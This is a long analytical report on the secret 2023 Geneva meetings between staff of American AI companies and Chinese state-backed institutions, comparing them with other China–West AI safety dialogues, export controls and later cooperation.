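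### What "unofficial" means for a state-backed institution

Whether participants needed permission to attend, had instructions, or had to report back afterwards matters more than whether they drew a state salary. A state salary doesn't make a scholar a government spokesperson, just as a professor at a public university in California doesn't speak for the governor.

The Chinese participants are more likely than the American or British ones to have had some form of approval, because Beijing controls its universities more tightly. A Tsinghua scholar going abroad to discuss AI policy with American companies probably needed the university's consent, though that may have come from a dean's office without the matter reaching a ministry. This is an inference from how Chinese universities work, as nobody has described how the Chinese participants came to be in Geneva.

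Even experienced participants use these terms loosely. The former senior American official who spoke to DefenseScoop recalled a Track II session on acceptable error rates in weapons at which "a Chinese official" suggested a safety level of 75%. The Americans couldn't believe that anyone would accept a one-in-four risk of an accident. The man then asked, possibly as a joke, whether the result would be one dead American. Either the session was less unofficial than "Track II" implies, or the American was using "official" for somebody who merely seemed close to the state. The Americans took offence, and they may have wondered whose opinion they had heard.

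The company staff in Geneva would have had the same difficulty. If a Tsinghua professor had spoken against registering large models, they might not have known whether this was a private view, an idea that a ministry wanted to test, or the ministry's settled position. Chinese participants who heard that the White House knew about the meeting might have taken employees of OpenAI or Anthropic for semi-official envoys. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to make sure participants understood the limits of each other's influence, so that they would not lose trust when a government or company later acted against what its people had said.

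### The second meeting and the October 2023 export controls

The second Geneva meeting took place in October 2023, the same month the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. The department issued the new rules on 17 October, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

The October 2022 rules were based on both a chip's computing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, so a manufacturer could keep selling to China by slowing the connection. The new chip rule dropped connection speed from the test and added a limit on "performance density", roughly the computing power packed into a given area of chip, to prevent future workarounds. It also required a licence to sell the restricted chips anywhere to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China,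 so that Chinese firms could not buy them through foreign subsidiaries.

The package also extended the controls on chipmaking equipment and added 13 Chinese entities to a trade blacklist. The blacklisting took effect at once, and the chip rule followed on 16 November. *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*, from the US National Association of Manufacturers, gives the date as 17 November. Either way, the new chip limits were not yet in force when the participants met in October. Nobody has published the day of the meeting, so it is unclear whether the participants knew the rules were coming. If they met after 17 October, it's hard to imagine that nobody brought the rules up.

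The export controls did not prohibit talks about AI safety. They covered chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputing, none of which was on the reported agenda in Geneva. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the rules as aimed at military uses of AI, and officials could want to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army while being content for engineers to discuss misinformation. It would still have been awkward to announce in the same month that the White House approved of private meetings between American AI companies and Chinese institutions, so officials who knew about the meetings had a good reason to say nothing.

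On 18 October, the day after the new American chip rules, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing. The full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", almost certainly a reference to the American controls. But it also welcomes cooperation on AI governance between governments, companies and research institutes, so a Chinese official who heard about the October meeting would have had little reason to object to it.

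## Other AI meetings between China and the West in late 2023

Chinese and Western experts met about AI at least three more times between October and December 2023, and the organisers published accounts of the events. Scientists gathered near Oxford, Tsinghua's security centre held talks with a mediation organisation from Geneva, and staff of American AI companies spoke at a forum in Hong Kong. People from Tsinghua took part in all three, so the university's involvement did not make the Geneva meetings unusual. Unofficial talks were not rare either. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review reported a dozen Track 1.5 and Track II discussions of AI between Chinese and Western groups since 2023.

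### The first International Dialogue on AI Safety

Four computer scientists convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The other two were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the event with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private discussions of public affairs.

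The organisers published the result on 31 October, just before the UK summit, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's centre, CHAI. Four of its 19 signatories held posts at Chinese institutions: Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua, Zeng Yi at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. None listed a current job at a frontier AI company, though the Beijing academy builds large models and Ya-Qin Zhang is a former president of Baidu.

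The signatories thought AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to make developers of frontier models accept independent audits. They also proposed "red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. Before releasing a system, developers would have to satisfy regulators that it would not cross any of them.

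Some of this overlaps with the Geneva agenda. Both groups discussed misinformation, for instance, and wanted more investment in safety research. The scientists at Ditchley Park called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Unlike the scientists, the staff in Geneva worked for companies that would have had to pay for this, and they could at least have explained the obstacles.

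A published text also lets readers catch mistakes. In its article on the Geneva talks, The Asia Business Daily mentioned a November statement by Chinese and Western scientists, including Yao, calling for international regulatory bodies and for 30% of research budgets to go to safety. This is almost certainly the Ditchley statement, whose actual recommendations are a third of research budgets for safety, an "international coordination process" and a network of research and governance institutions. Readers can check this in the English or Chinese version. The Geneva talks have no such text, so when two accounts differ, readers can only guess which is more accurate.

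The scientists kept to this model. Yao also signed the statements from later meetings in Beijing and Venice, according to FAR AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Guest and Williams noted that some of the Beijing signatories came from companies.

### Tsinghua and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue

On 24 October 2023, CISS, Tsinghua's security centre, held a dialogue on AI with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD). HD is separate from the Shaikh Group, and no account connects it with the meetings that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere attended. The two organisations are easy to confuse because both mediate in armed conflicts and both brought people from Tsinghua into talks on AI in October 2023, and HD has its headquarters in Geneva. HD is much better documented than the Shaikh Group. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) describes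 HD as an international organisation that was founded in 1999, has more than 300 staff and has worked in China since 2008.

The October talks also covered different topics. According to CISS's 3 November account, the first session dealt with possible joint projects, and HD's representatives argued for a dialogue on the risks of military AI. In the second, participants compared Chinese and EU approaches to AI governance. CISS listed nine participants, five from Chinese universities and institutes, four from HD, and none from an AI company.

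HD's military proposal led to a series of talks. CISS and HD held four rounds with Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, the last in Munich with more than 30 scholars, according to CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The participants worked through cases such as a military decision-support system that misidentifies a civilian ship. The published summary recommends inviting people from defence and foreign-policy institutions as observers, which would give the series closer ties to government than the company talks were reported to have.

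The 24 October talks appear to have been as closed as the Geneva ones, since CISS disclosed the topics and a single proposal but no record of the discussion. However, anyone could read within ten days that the talks had taken place and who had attended.

### The Hong Kong forum

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and Tsinghua held their International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum on 8 and 9 December 2023. According to HKUST, about 400 people attended the first day and others watched a live broadcast. The guests of honour included the deputy commissioner of China's foreign ministry in Hong Kong and a deputy director of Beijing's Liaison Office there. HKUST published the speakers and their topics a week beforehand in its *Schedule* (2023).

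Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, chaired a session on frontier AI safety on the second afternoon and published a summary. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic presented the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it sorts its models into "AI Safety Levels" and applies stricter safeguards as the risks increase. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, argued by video link that people need to oversee models, foresee how they will develop, and understand how they work.

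Sellitto then sat on a panel with Zhou Bowen, a Tsinghua professor, and others to discuss how to test models and how much to spend on safety. Zhou expected that aligning a model would one day take more computing power than training it, so he wanted more spending on alignment. In a later panel, the CISS deputy director Chen Qi agreed with Angela Zhang, a Hong Kong law professor, that politicians had to move away from competitive language, such as talk of export controls, and recognise common interests.

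Sellitto, an Anthropic executive, discussed testing and safety budgets with a Tsinghua professor on a public stage two months after the second Geneva meeting and a month before the newspaper disclosed it. Nobody has reported whether he had been in Geneva. Much of the reported Geneva agenda could evidently be discussed in public, at least in general terms.

Unlike the Geneva talks, the forum also included Chinese companies. Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of Baichuan, spoke on the first day. Speakers from Zhipu and Huawei followed on the second, with Zhipu's talk covering the alignment of large language models in practice. According to the programme, however, the Chinese developers had their own panel, and none of them shared one with Anthropic.

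Companies from both sides had attended the UK summit a month earlier. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit confirmed governments and organisations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere alongside the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent. Tencent was therefore willing to discuss AI safety with Western companies, at least when a government was the host. This is only weak evidence that the organisers of the Geneva talks chose to leave Tencent out, because a state invitation carries far more weight than one from a private mediator.

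The public events drew Chinese academics with access to policymakers. Xue Lan, who chaired the forum's academic committee, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts both Xue and Yao among the "key policy entrepreneurs" in Chinese AI governance. The same few people also took part in several events. Xiao Qian, who helps run the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, joined the HD talks and chaired a session in Hong Kong. CISS (2024) explains that Xiao was also vice dean of the Tsinghua institute behind the forum. The unnamed Tsinghua participants in Geneva may have come from this circle, but nobody has confirmed it.

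| Event | Convener | Company staff present | Chinese side | Secrecy | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva meetings, July and October 2023 | Shaikh Group | OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere | Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions; no names | No announcement; disclosed by the press in January 2024 | None |
| International Dialogue on AI Safety, October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang | None from a frontier AI company among the signatories | Four signatories, from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing academy | Private discussion; public list of signatories | Joint statement in English and Chinese |
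| CISS–HD dialogue, 24 October 2023 | CISS and HD | None on the list | Five named scholars, from Tsinghua and two other institutions | Private discussion; names public within ten days | Short summary |
| Hong Kong forum, 8–9 December 2023 | HKUST and Tsinghua | Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft, Meta, Baichuan, Zhipu, Huawei and others | Academics, officials and companies | None; live broadcast | Programme, recording and a draft report on safety practices |

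Geneva was the only one of the four where people from frontier AI companies met Chinese experts behind closed doors. The Ditchley Park and CISS–HD talks were also private, but no one from those companies is on record as attending. In Hong Kong, company staff spoke in public. Geneva was also the only one whose organisers published nothing about it.

### Geneva and the October 2023 best practices

Guest and colleagues wrote their guide to organising such talks for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, which published it on 31 October 2023, too late for the Shaikh Group to have followed it. The guide draws on three past cases, including the Pugwash conferences, and on handbooks for Track II talks, which are mostly about ending violent conflicts. The three writers also used their own judgement, and admitted they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues. One of them, Fynn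 Heide, signed the Ditchley statement and was the press contact for the event. They had in mind a dialogue more like Ditchley than Geneva, in which mainly technical experts discuss catastrophic risks from AI systems that don't do what their makers intend. Departing from their advice is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

The Geneva organisers followed several of the guide's recommendations. They met on neutral ground and kept confidential who said what. Even after the press disclosure, no remark made in the room has been publicly attributed to a participant. The guide also advises against dwelling on military uses of AI, because people tend to treat national security as zero-sum. No account of the Geneva agenda mentions weapons, whereas HD was proposing them as a subject that same October.

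The Geneva talks departed most clearly from the recommendations of Guest and colleagues by having no readout (a short public summary). The Shaikh Group also didn't publish some of the participants' names, which Guest and colleagues had suggested as a compromise. Guest and colleagues recommended a narrow agenda too, because people who try to cover every possible harm will have time to treat each one only superficially. The reported Geneva agenda was broader, ranging from misinformation to research funding in two meetings.

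The talks partly matched the guide's advice on the mix of countries. The guide favours including participants from third countries so that talks feel less like a contest between the United States and China, and Cohere is Canadian. But it also warns that most countries with leading AI experts are American allies, which can leave the Chinese side feeling outnumbered. Including a single Canadian company probably made the talks less balanced overall.

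Much of the rest is impossible to judge, including whether the Shaikh Group avoided politically biased funding, because it is not known who paid for the Geneva talks. Guest and colleagues wanted politically neutral funders. They cited Pugwash as a warning, since it lost credibility in the United States because so much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom Americans saw as biased towards communism.

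Almost as little is known about the mood of the talks. The guide recommends joint "truth-seeking" instead of bargaining. The word "negotiator" suggests bargaining, but the plan for more technical sessions suggests truth-seeking. It is also not known whether the same people came in July and October, which matters because repeated meetings build trust while new participants widen the network. The accounts don't mention interpreters or any rules from the organisers against sharing technical know-how. To limit leaks, the guide suggests considering only researchers who don't work on the most advanced systems. The Geneva organisers invited the companies that build those systems, and it is not known whether they considered the risk of leaks when choosing staff.

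It is also unknown how well the Shaikh Group chaired the talks. The guide cites Peter Jones, a Track II practitioner, for the idea that a facilitator can supply facts, explain what participants seem to mean, or point out how the conversation is going. Jones once broke a deadlock by observing that each side thought its own politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each was waiting for the other to move first. Shaikh's experience as a mediator would have helped him make observations like this, but would have been much less help in supplying facts about alignment research.

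### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Secrecy makes it easier for people to attend. American officials under President Lyndon Johnson avoided Pugwash because they feared being attacked for dealing with communist stooges, and an AI company's lawyers could have had a similar fear about meeting state-backed Chinese institutions in the same month as new chip controls. Guest and colleagues add that a sensible proposal can become controversial because people know who made it. If a Tsinghua professor had suggested a test for dangerous models, some in Washington would have distrusted it because of who suggested it.

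Private talks also allow people to depart from their side's official line. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) had already held such talks with Chinese, American and other experts, including former officials with military and intelligence backgrounds. HD's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* says the two-year process was discreet so that participants could "break away from public positions". Sellitto's talk in Hong Kong was broadcast live, which suited describing a policy his company was happy to advertise but would not have suited explaining which of its safety tests had failed.

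Secrecy does much less to protect a company's know-how, since the rivals who might use it are already at the meeting. It may even make leaks more likely, because people speak more freely when they expect no record. Guest and colleagues thought the added risk was small, because researchers who want to share an insight can already do so at a conference. But Guest and Williams pointed out that fear of disclosure might still make developers reluctant to send staff.

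The Ditchley statement gave campaigners and regulators a figure they could put to any developer, a third of research spending on safety, and the names of four prominent Chinese scientists who agreed with it. If the experts in Geneva privately agreed on something equally specific, only they and the people they briefed could act on it, and it couldn't reassure competitors who didn't know it existed.

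Secrecy also reduces legitimacy. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, invited journalists so that nobody could dismiss it as "a secretive meeting of scientists" whose conclusions everyone else had to accept. The US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad later adopted the conference's recommendations. But Asilomar was mostly a meeting of Americans and their allies, and some of the Geneva participants would probably have stayed away if reporters had been present. Guest and colleagues generally considered press access less important than confidentiality for the talks they had in mind.

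Organisers can keep most of the benefit of secrecy and avoid some of its drawbacks by holding talks in private and publishing the substance later. HD's process ended in a public draft code. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams published nothing for several years, so two meetings without a public document are not unusual in themselves. In autumn 2023 the Shaikh Group had good reason to hide the guest list but less reason to withhold the policy proposals, which it could have released without names.

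## The January 2024 disclosure and the reactions to it

Murgia's article appeared on 11 January 2024, about three months after the second Geneva meeting. By the next day, Firstpost in India, The Asia Business Daily in South Korea and the Daily Caller News Foundation in the United States had published their own versions, all mentioning the secrecy in the headline. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES covered the story on 17 January and described the two meetings as a series running "throughout 2023". Coverage then faded quickly. The *Financial Times* mentioned the talks again later that month in an interview with President Biden's science adviser, which Today in the Markets reposted.

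### Who commented and who didn't

OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua University all declined to comment on their part in the talks, according to Firstpost. Cohen contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua, the White House and the Shaikh Group, but none had replied when he published on 12 January. The Shaikh Group's silence is surprising because its chief executive had just explained to the *Financial Times*, on the record, why he had brought the two sides together. The group may have decided that one interview was enough, or it may have missed Cohen's request.

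The Weekly Voice reports that Shaikh also wanted global standards for the safety of AI models, but Cohen's quotes from him don't mention this. Shaikh may well have said it, since one of the participants also talked to the newspaper about international standards.

None of the four organisations that declined to comment is on record as calling the story false. That and Shaikh's confirmation make the outline fairly reliable, but they don't corroborate details such as who went and what they proposed. Confidentiality probably explains much of the silence. If the participants had promised not to discuss the meetings, a company that confirmed its own attendance would also have confirmed Tsinghua's.

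Tsinghua sometimes publicizes such talks itself. Less than three months after the disclosure, Tsinghua CISS published its interim report on the dialogue with Brookings. The hosts chose when to make that dialogue public, whereas the Geneva talks became public when a newspaper reported them.

### Officials and politicians

Arati Prabhakar, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the White House adviser interviewed in late January. According to Asia News Network's *Hopes expressed for US-China collaboration on AI* (2024), she told the *Financial Times* that the United States had to try to work with Beijing on AI and that "steps have been taken to engage in that process". She thought both countries could agree on wanting safe and effective technology. The *Financial Times* article also mentioned the newspaper's own story about the company meetings, but the remarks it quoted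 from her were about cooperation between the two countries in general.

On 29 January, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin told a news conference that AI needed a coordinated response, "not decoupling, severing of supply chains nor fence-building". The last phrase was presumably a reference to Washington's "small yard, high fence" policy. Like the embassy's reply to the *Financial Times*, his answer stated general policy and did not mention the Geneva meetings. No fuller response from Chinese officials or state media has surfaced.

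Members of Congress seem to have ignored the story, although Guest and Williams noted that some American policymakers were already complaining that the United States had to make concessions to China just to get talks. The nearest thing to a congressional objection came more than two years later and concerned a different event. In a June 2026 letter published by his office, the Republican senator Tom Cotton complained that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI at which two of the four speakers were "Chinese government affiliates". One was a professor at Tsinghua, which Cotton called a crown jewel of China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian research for military purposes. He also pointed to the university's defence laboratories. His argument would apply equally to the Tsinghua participants in Geneva.

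### Commentators

The people who welcomed the talks mostly did so in passing. DailyAI called them a rare instance of cooperation between the two powers, but added that "we ultimately know little of the outcome". The Asia Business Daily presented them as a step towards shared guardrails. Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an investment firm, gave them two paragraphs in its *State of AI newsletter* (2024) and thought readers could reasonably see them as a welcome sign. It also expressed a doubt about the wording of the agenda, discussed in the section on legitimacy below.

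Some China analysts were more interested in who was taking part. On 13 January the research firm Trivium China, which follows Chinese policy for paying clients, asked in *Subbing in industry* (2024) whether companies and experts might manage what governments couldn't. But the governments were close to holding their own talks. Biden and Xi had endorsed official AI talks two months earlier, and a meeting that January between Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, indicated that the talks would begin in the spring.

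The day after Trivium's item, The Wire China ran a long article on the return of Track II dialogues, which had declined during Donald Trump's first term and the pandemic, and on whether they could really help stabilise relations. In *The Return of Backchannel Diplomacy*, a newsletter writer named Matt wrote more bluntly about an envoy named Cui, evidently the former ambassador Cui Tiankai, who had reappeared in Washington. Matt argued that Cui had to be there on the Communist Party's behalf, because nobody of his standing in the Party can leave China without permission. That reasoning is weaker for a university researcher, but it explains why some analysts doubt that the Chinese side of such talks is ever fully private.

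People who write about AI safety said almost as little about the talks as Congress did. The podcast Last Week in AI's *#151* (2024), released on 21 January, listed "secret AI diplomacy" among its subjects. A few weeks later, three staff members of Concordia AI made the general case for engaging with China in The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*. They argued that China was much more active on AI safety than many Western commentators supposed, and that dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons threatened everybody. They listed the Bletchley Declaration, the scientists' joint statement of October 2023 and the planned government talks as signs of progress, but not the Geneva meetings. Those meetings had produced no publication for them to build on, which is probably also why so few others discussed them.

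### The Weekly Voice commentary

The fullest criticism is an unsigned commentary carried by the Weekly Voice. Its author and original publisher are unknown, so readers can't judge the writer's expertise or interests.

The writer accepted that the companies' worries about existential risk were legitimate but called their staff naive for discussing the risk with institutions under Communist Party control. Parts of the piece are careless. The writer praised the companies that "wisely chose to avoid" the meetings, though nobody has reported why Google DeepMind or the big Chinese firms were absent. The writer also described China as passing scientific knowledge to "a totalitarian regime", presumably meaning that the American companies were passing it to China.

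Even so, the commentary contains four objections that better-informed critics could also make. Two of them, that nobody could verify Chinese promises and that the companies got ahead of allied governments, assume the people in Geneva were making a deal, but as far as anyone knows, they made none. The other two, about legitimacy and leaks, don't depend on a deal, because informal conversations can raise both problems.

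### Promises nobody could check

The writer faulted the companies for not addressing how they would verify Beijing's compliance with an agreement, or how far they could trust a government that had broken earlier international commitments. Verification would be a serious problem for a treaty. If a Chinese developer promised to test every model for its ability to help make a pathogen before releasing it, an outsider would have trouble finding out whether the developer had run the test properly or ignored a bad result. The same is true of an American developer.

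The objection mostly fails as a criticism of the Geneva meetings, though, because Track II participants can't make promises on a government's behalf. An article in China-US Focus gave a more useful version of the same worry, about military AI. The writer expected that even parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify and enforce, and thought Track II dialogues about practice rather than principles would probably be the most productive. Past meetings of that kind had worked through cases and clarified terms, and definitions don't need to be verified.

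Later events suggest that technical exchange can make safety claims easier to check. The Carnegie Endowment reported in May 2026 that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's Jack Clark had found the results similar to his company's. Laboratories that can compare measurements of the same danger don't have to rely entirely on each other's word. Outsiders can also track which developers publish safety test results. According to a column in Jewish World Review, only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported such results alongside any release over the previous year.

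### Getting ahead of the governments

The Weekly Voice writer wanted the G7, the group of large advanced democracies, to agree on a negotiating position on AI safety before individual companies talked to China. Otherwise the companies might reveal that position or weaken the democracies' leverage. The writer also feared that Beijing would use the meetings to push for international limits on American technology. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, made this second point more carefully. It accepted that people who propose AI agreements may have good intentions, but warned that an agreement limiting the development or spread of American AI could undermine the peace and prosperity it was meant to protect.

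By the writer's own account, the allies had no common position yet, so the companies had none to reveal. The companies also couldn't trade away government policy, such as the chip controls that Beijing would most like loosened. Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, told Asia News Network in January 2024 that American policies on AI safety and on chips ran on "entirely separate tracks", with little or no scope for trade-offs between them. More than two years later, the Carnegie Endowment still wanted Washington to reject any deal that traded chips for safety.

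Unofficial talks can also help governments reach a position. In Brookings' account of its own dialogue with Tsinghua, Hass and Kahl said both teams had worked discreetly partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing directly with each other. Because private talks require no government concessions, they also avoid the complaint that a government is giving something up in exchange for dialogue.

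Part of the objection still holds, because a company has its own interests in AI rules. It may want light rules, or rules that are expensive for smaller rivals to follow, and it can argue for either in the name of safety. In its May 2026 article, the Carnegie Endowment also recommended that government work closely with frontier developers, because they know their products best, while staying aware of what those companies want for themselves. That puts officials in charge, with the companies advising them. In Geneva, company staff did the talking, and there is no sign that anyone in the room was responsible for noticing when a company's interest differed from the public's.

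### Lending legitimacy

The commentary's writer objected to any partnership with Tsinghua. The writer cited the persecution of the Uyghurs, calling it an ongoing genocide, and complained that the participants had not acknowledged it.

When Britain invited China to its AI summit, critics made a similar complaint about the Chinese government. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, answered that he could not keep the British public safe "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", according to CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. Elon Musk said at the end of the summit that it would have been pointless without the Chinese. If a model built in China could help somebody start a pandemic, the people who know how Chinese developers test their models are worth talking to, whatever one thinks of their government.

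Cleverly's answer is more convincing from him than from the companies, because he was a minister who had to defend the invitation in Parliament. But the Geneva meetings conferred much less status than a summit, because governments gain prestige from public meetings and the organisers kept these out of public view for six months. Whatever legitimacy Tsinghua gained in January 2024 came mostly from the newspaper's disclosure.

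The negotiator had described a plan to align AI systems with the norms and values of each society. Air Street Press observed that official Communist Party rhetoric often uses such phrases, which many China watchers read as an attempt to reduce human rights to a merely Western ideal. If Western companies adopted the phrase in a joint text, Beijing could quote it in later arguments about what its chatbots may not discuss. That would harm Chinese users more than the companies. But it is not known which side suggested the wording, which comes from one unnamed person's description of sessions that may never have taken place. Drafting a joint text would also have given the Western participants a chance to object to it.

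### Leaks and espionage

The commentary warned that China could use the meetings to obtain confidential information "through subterfuge or espionage". One danger is that a participant reveals something because of what is on the agenda. A separate one is that an intelligence service uses the trip to steal something nobody meant to discuss.

In a May 2024 proposal for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest and Williams considered which subjects people could discuss at such talks without revealing how to build more dangerous systems or how capable a country's systems already are. They judged a subject unlikely to help a rival build anything if people could discuss it usefully without unpublished technical details. They judged it unlikely to reveal a country's strengths or weaknesses if people could discuss it without unpublished information about what particular systems can do.

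Many subjects are suitable for such talks. Experts can compare countries' experience of regulation, such as whether one national regulator works better than several. They can discuss which dangers need international rules, or go through published research on how models deceive people. Guest and Williams also looked for technical work that makes AI safer without making it much more useful. One example was preventing accidents caused by interactions between AI systems, like the 2010 "flash crash", when interacting trading algorithms briefly sank American share prices. This research concerns interactions between systems, so sharing it does little to improve any one of them. Another example was detecting when a system behaves abnormally.

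Guest and Williams showed that discussing even these subjects can reveal sensitive information. If an engineer mentions that a company has started testing its models for help with cyberattacks, listeners may infer, rightly or wrongly, that the models have become good at it. They may infer something similar from a sudden tightening of safeguards. Explaining in detail how a company audits a model can expose its design or training data. The safest conversation is also not always the most useful, because researchers would learn more from problems seen in unreleased systems than from published papers. Guest and Williams did not try to settle how much usefulness to give up for security.

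It is also unclear whether revealing capabilities makes an AI race more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite two formal models of such races. More disclosure increases the danger in the older model, but in the newer one it does so only when a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Guest and Williams consider national security a stronger reason for caution, since a rival who learns that a country's AI systems are fragile knows where to attack.

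The reported Geneva agenda does only moderately well by their test. Misinformation and policy proposals are easy to discuss from public sources. Investment in safety research is riskier, because what a company funds can hint at what its systems can do. The planned sessions on aligning models with each society's laws would have been riskier still, since they could have strayed into reinforcement learning from human feedback. Discussing how to write clear rules would have been fairly harmless, but explaining how to train a model to follow them efficiently could have helped a competitor. This risk is the best argument against the meetings, and it applies whether or not anyone signed anything. There is no evidence of a leak.

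A careful agenda doesn't prevent theft. Guest and Williams left espionage out of their proposal and said they would welcome analysis of it by others. Ordinary precautions would help, such as travelling with an empty laptop and sending people who don't know the most valuable secrets. But spies can also learn from American AI companies without meeting them in Geneva. By April 2026 the companies were more worried about what competitors could learn from their products, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported. The three firms had begun sharing information to detect Chinese competitors who were using the outputs of the American models to improve their own.

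## Contact between American and Chinese AI companies from 2024 to 2026

### Whether the Geneva meetings continued

The negotiator who spoke to the *Financial Times* expected more Geneva sessions on aligning AI systems with each society's laws and norms. No account of a third session has surfaced. News stories linking the Shaikh Group to AI, such as one in *The Asia Business Daily*, all describe the two 2023 meetings.

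The lack of public reports of later meetings is weak evidence that the series ended, because the first two meetings were also unknown to the public until people talked to a reporter. Still, by 2026 journalists were following contact between American and Chinese AI experts so closely that *The New York Times* reported one awkward conversation at a closed meeting in Singapore. A company series that had run for three years would probably have leaked too. Most likely, the series ended or its participants moved to other forums. Nobody has given a reason, but press coverage of the first two meetings had ended the secrecy that some participants may have wanted, and the governments were about to start talks of their own.

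### The official talks of May 2024

When Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023) called the agreement a modest result and noted that the form and substance of the talks were still unclear. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and nobody has reported that a company from either country attended.

The meeting ended without decisions, deliverables or a joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), although both governments expressed satisfaction. Later commentators mostly blame the choice of delegates. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) wrote that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme dangers of AI in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington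 to lift its export controls. Singer works at Carnegie and convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, described the same mismatch and said it pulled the discussion towards politics and trade. Unlike Singer, they thought the meeting was about military uses of AI. No minutes were published, so readers can't tell which account is right. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks as one way of steadying the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. A Chinese delegate might say the mismatch lay in the Americans' refusal to discuss chips.

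Company engineers would probably not have saved the meeting. The American side already had people who could discuss testing models, but the Chinese side had nobody for them to discuss it with. The 2023 Geneva meetings may have had a milder version of this problem if the Tsinghua participants worked on policy and the company staff worked on models, but nobody outside the meetings knows.

AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the May talks for the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. People who ran the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have linked the statement to their own work. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, which makes both claims look weaker.

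The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

### Signatures and standards

While the officials made no progress, the names of American and Chinese companies began to appear on the same documents. On 21 May 2024, a week after the official talks in Geneva, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that succeeded the British one. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Zhipu, which was the only one from mainland China at the time.

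Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks from its models and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that gave real help to someone making a biological weapon, and would then have to explain how it tests for that.

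All three Western companies from the Geneva meetings had therefore accepted the same safety text as a Chinese developer. No one has shown that the Geneva meetings achieved as much. The text is voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds, and no inspector checks them. Governments had collected the signatures, so the companies could have signed without any contact with one another.

Zhipu's signature didn't protect it from the chip dispute either. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist, so American firms need a licence to send it technology covered by the export rules. Discussing published safety research with Zhipu remains legal, but a company lawyer would review such a conversation much more carefully.

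In September 2024 Tencent, Baidu and Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, worked with Microsoft, Google and Meta on a security standard for large language models. Tencent and Baidu were two of the big Chinese firms missing from the Geneva talks, and Google's AI laboratory had received only a briefing there. The standard covered the supply chain, meaning the data, software and outside suppliers that go into a model. Poisoned datasets and tampered software are a problem for Chinese and American companies alike, and engineers can write rules against them without addressing what a chatbot may say about politics. Competitors also risk little by discussing the subject, since much of it is ordinary software security.

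This was cooperation between companies from both countries on a practical subject, with a published result. It doesn't show whether the contributors met in person, because people who write standards do much of the work by circulating drafts.

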